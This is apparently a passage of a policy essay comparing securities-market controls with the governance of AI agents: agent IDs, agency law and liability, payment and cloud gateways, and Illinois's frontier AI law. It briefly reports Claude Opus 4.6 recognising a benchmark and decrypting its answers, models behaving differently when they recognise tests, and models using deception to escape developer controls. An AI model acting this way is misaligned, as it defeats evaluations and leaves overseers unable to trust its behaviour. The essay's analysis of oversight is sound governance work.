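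Tests of ability have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that during a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers, so its score in those runs did not measure research skill. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model's output stated too often that it was being tested.

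The limited launch that RTS 6 requires of trading algorithms carries over to AI agents better than simulation does, because the agent does real work under tight limits. The developer can compare the agent's behaviour during the launch with its behaviour in tests, and OpenAI has begun to track this difference. But a small launch can easily miss a rare fault. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that the fault won't appear in a launch of 1,000 tasks.

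### An ID for every agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show that an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the organisation that puts it to work).

Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), separates three parts of such a system. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as the shop's owner. Certification gives some assurance about how the agent behaves. The agent ID holds this and other information about one running copy of an agent, called an instance.

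If the shop's agent emailed a supplier, the supplier could use the ID to find out whose agent it was and where to complain. India's exchanges can enforce the use of IDs by rejecting algorithmic orders that lack one. But the recipient of an email usually cannot tell whether an unlabelled sender is a person or a program. IDs would therefore mostly label agents whose users have no reason to hide their identity, unless mail providers and websites gave labelled agents better access or refused unlabelled ones.

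An ID for one instance leads to a single user, unlike an Indian algorithm ID, which covers everyone who uses the same program. To find every agent affected by a faulty update, an investigator would also need the instance ID to record the model's version.

Certification has the same weakness as testing, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its certificate would then describe only its behaviour in the test. Linking an agent to a legal person is more dependable because it does not require predicting what the agent will do.

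Two governments have begun to work on such systems. In June 2026, China published a national standard for connecting AI agents, with a unified system of identity codes (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) describes the standard's seven parts as guidance standards, which suggests that companies don't have to follow them.

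Estonia has drafted a state register that would link an agent's code to a person, so that authorities could check who the agent was acting for. At first, each individual could register only one agent, and companies could register none. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete and contradictory. Its development manager said that agents would also need strong authentication and a secure way to sign. Without these, a thief who copied the code could act in the owner's name, and the register would point to the wrong person. None of Estonia's ministries approved the draft by the deadline.

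A permanent ID could also expose the person behind the agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, raises this concern. If the same ID appears on someone's purchases, emails and medical appointments, anyone who collects those records can combine them. A possible compromise is to identify the person by a code instead of a name, as the American audit trail for share trading does with customers.

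### Who answers for the agent

The law of agency governs people who act for others (their principals), such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, applies this law to AI agents and identifies three problems that also arise in the shop. The agent may have information about a supplier's late deliveries that the owner lacks and cannot easily discover. Her instruction to "keep us in stock" does not settle whether the agent may sign a two-year contract. The agent might also favour a supplier that pays the AI company a commission, and a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

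Kolt notes an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and he does not argue that agency law already applies to AI agents. Some of the scholars he cites think even comparing AI agents to legal agents is unhelpful. Bayern argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected actions by algorithms. Chesterman thinks it stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

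Their objection is strong on remedies. A disloyal human agent can lose his money or his licence, but a program has neither, so the duty of loyalty has an effect only if it binds a company or a person. Kolt's three problems are still a good guide to what the owner's contract with the AI company should settle.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training AI models with insights from agency law and suggests that regulators could rely on non-binding standards (soft law). It contrasts this approach with Kolt's, which would hold the makers of agents liable in a way that resembles product liability. Better training might prevent some disloyal purchases, but it would not determine who pays for those that still occur.

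*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law also covers third parties who deal with an agent. A supplier who receives an AI agent's order for 5,000 mugs, for example, needs to know whether the order binds the shop using the agent. On an exchange this question rarely arises, because the broker must settle the trades it sends.

Several people may have had some control over an agent, and each can blame the others. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises Lior's answer as strict liability, with the developer and the deployer both treated as principals and jointly liable where appropriate. Suppose a shop owner deploys an agent whose faulty code costs customers $40,000, and the owner has only $5,000. If the owner and the AI company were jointly liable, the customers could collect the full $40,000 from the company, which could then seek a share from the owner.

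The AI company would then be a gatekeeper, like a broker under the market access rule. A broker can check the whole order before sending it, but the AI company may know nothing about the website where its model's code will run. Strict liability could therefore make it pay for harm it had no way to foresee, and it might respond by turning small businesses away.

China's Supreme People's Court, by contrast, requires proof of fault in cases about software-based generative AI, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the greater the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. An official at Britain's data protection regulator said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents*. The regulator has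 asked three AI companies about their testing of agents but has not found any of them in breach.

### Building the missing gateways

American brokers did not have to check every order until the SEC banned naked access, which let customers send orders to exchanges without those checks. The ban made brokers a gateway to the market, and governments could create similar gateways for AI agents. A 2026 column in the Straits Times, *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age*, compares doing so to requiring banks to identify their customers.

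Payment networks are the easiest place to start, because banks already have licences, capital and records. A bank could issue a separate card for each agent, with a spending cap and a list of permitted sellers. Cloud hosts, which rent out computers, could identify customers who run large numbers of agents and cut off those who cause harm. Mail providers, code hosts and AI companies could apply similar controls at the interfaces where other programs connect to their services. The AI company's interface covers all three of the shop agent's jobs, because every action begins with a request to the model.

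Each of these gateways would have drawbacks. One is a loss of privacy, because a company that checks what agents do has to collect information about their users. Anthropic already requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable to help it find and fix ways around the safeguards. The June 2026 order could lead AI companies to collect users' nationality too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for this.

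Gateways would also concentrate power, because a few payment, cloud and AI companies could decide which agents may operate. Some of these companies sell agents of their own. A customer refused by one licensed broker can try hundreds of others, but a shop that loses access to the main card networks may be unable to do business.

Someone can avoid some of the checks by downloading an open model and running it on her own computer, without using an AI company's interface or a cloud host. Her agent still needs a bank to pay most suppliers, and most of its emails will reach people through a few large mail providers. A gateway is therefore harder to avoid where an action affects someone else than where the model chooses the action. Brokers' checks are also placed at this later point, between the program and the exchange.

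This arrangement would cover purchases well and email partly. It would cover software least, because code can run privately for a long time before it affects anyone else's system.

### What frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the state laws as an emerging national standard in practice. Illinois's law goes furthest, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state passed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

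The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The table compares its duties with the methods used in securities markets.

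| Securities method | Closest duty in Illinois | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk controls | A published safety framework | The public can read it |
| Yearly self-assessment | A yearly independent audit from 2028 | An outsider does the checking |
| Reports of significant disruptions | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Only very serious events count |
| Registration of algorithms | A yearly filing and a public list of developers | It identifies companies, not agents |
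| Limits on each order | None | The developer chooses its own safeguards |
| A record of every order | None | The developer keeps documents, not a full record of actions |
| Trading halts | None | No official gains the power to stop a model |

The safety framework resembles a broker's written controls under the market access rule. The developer chooses the thresholds, publishes them and can be fined for not following them. As with the broker's controls, the weakness is that a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one.

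The independent audit is stricter than most of what securities regulators require. European trading firms assess themselves, and Knight Capital had to hire an outside consultant only after its loss. In Illinois the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the materials reasonably needed for the audit but may require that they be read on its premises, an arrangement Giancarlo wanted for source code. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

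The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the published framework and transparency reports. He can do much of this without understanding the model, by comparing the developer's promises with records of what it did. A developer could pass with a weak framework that it followed carefully. If the framework relies on tests that the model recognises as tests, the audit may confirm that the developer ran them but fail to show how the model behaves in use.

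The definition of a critical safety incident partly allows for this difference. It covers cases where a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. But the developer has to notice the deception before reporting it, and the 72 hours begin only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

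An ordinary failure of the shop's agent, such as a $40,000 theft of customers' money, would fall far below the threshold for a report. Most trading errors are also too small to threaten the financial system, but securities regulators cover them anyway because the limits apply to every order. The Illinois law has no equivalent limits on everyday actions, and it does not give the shop's customers a right to sue the developer. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the main duties cover, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.
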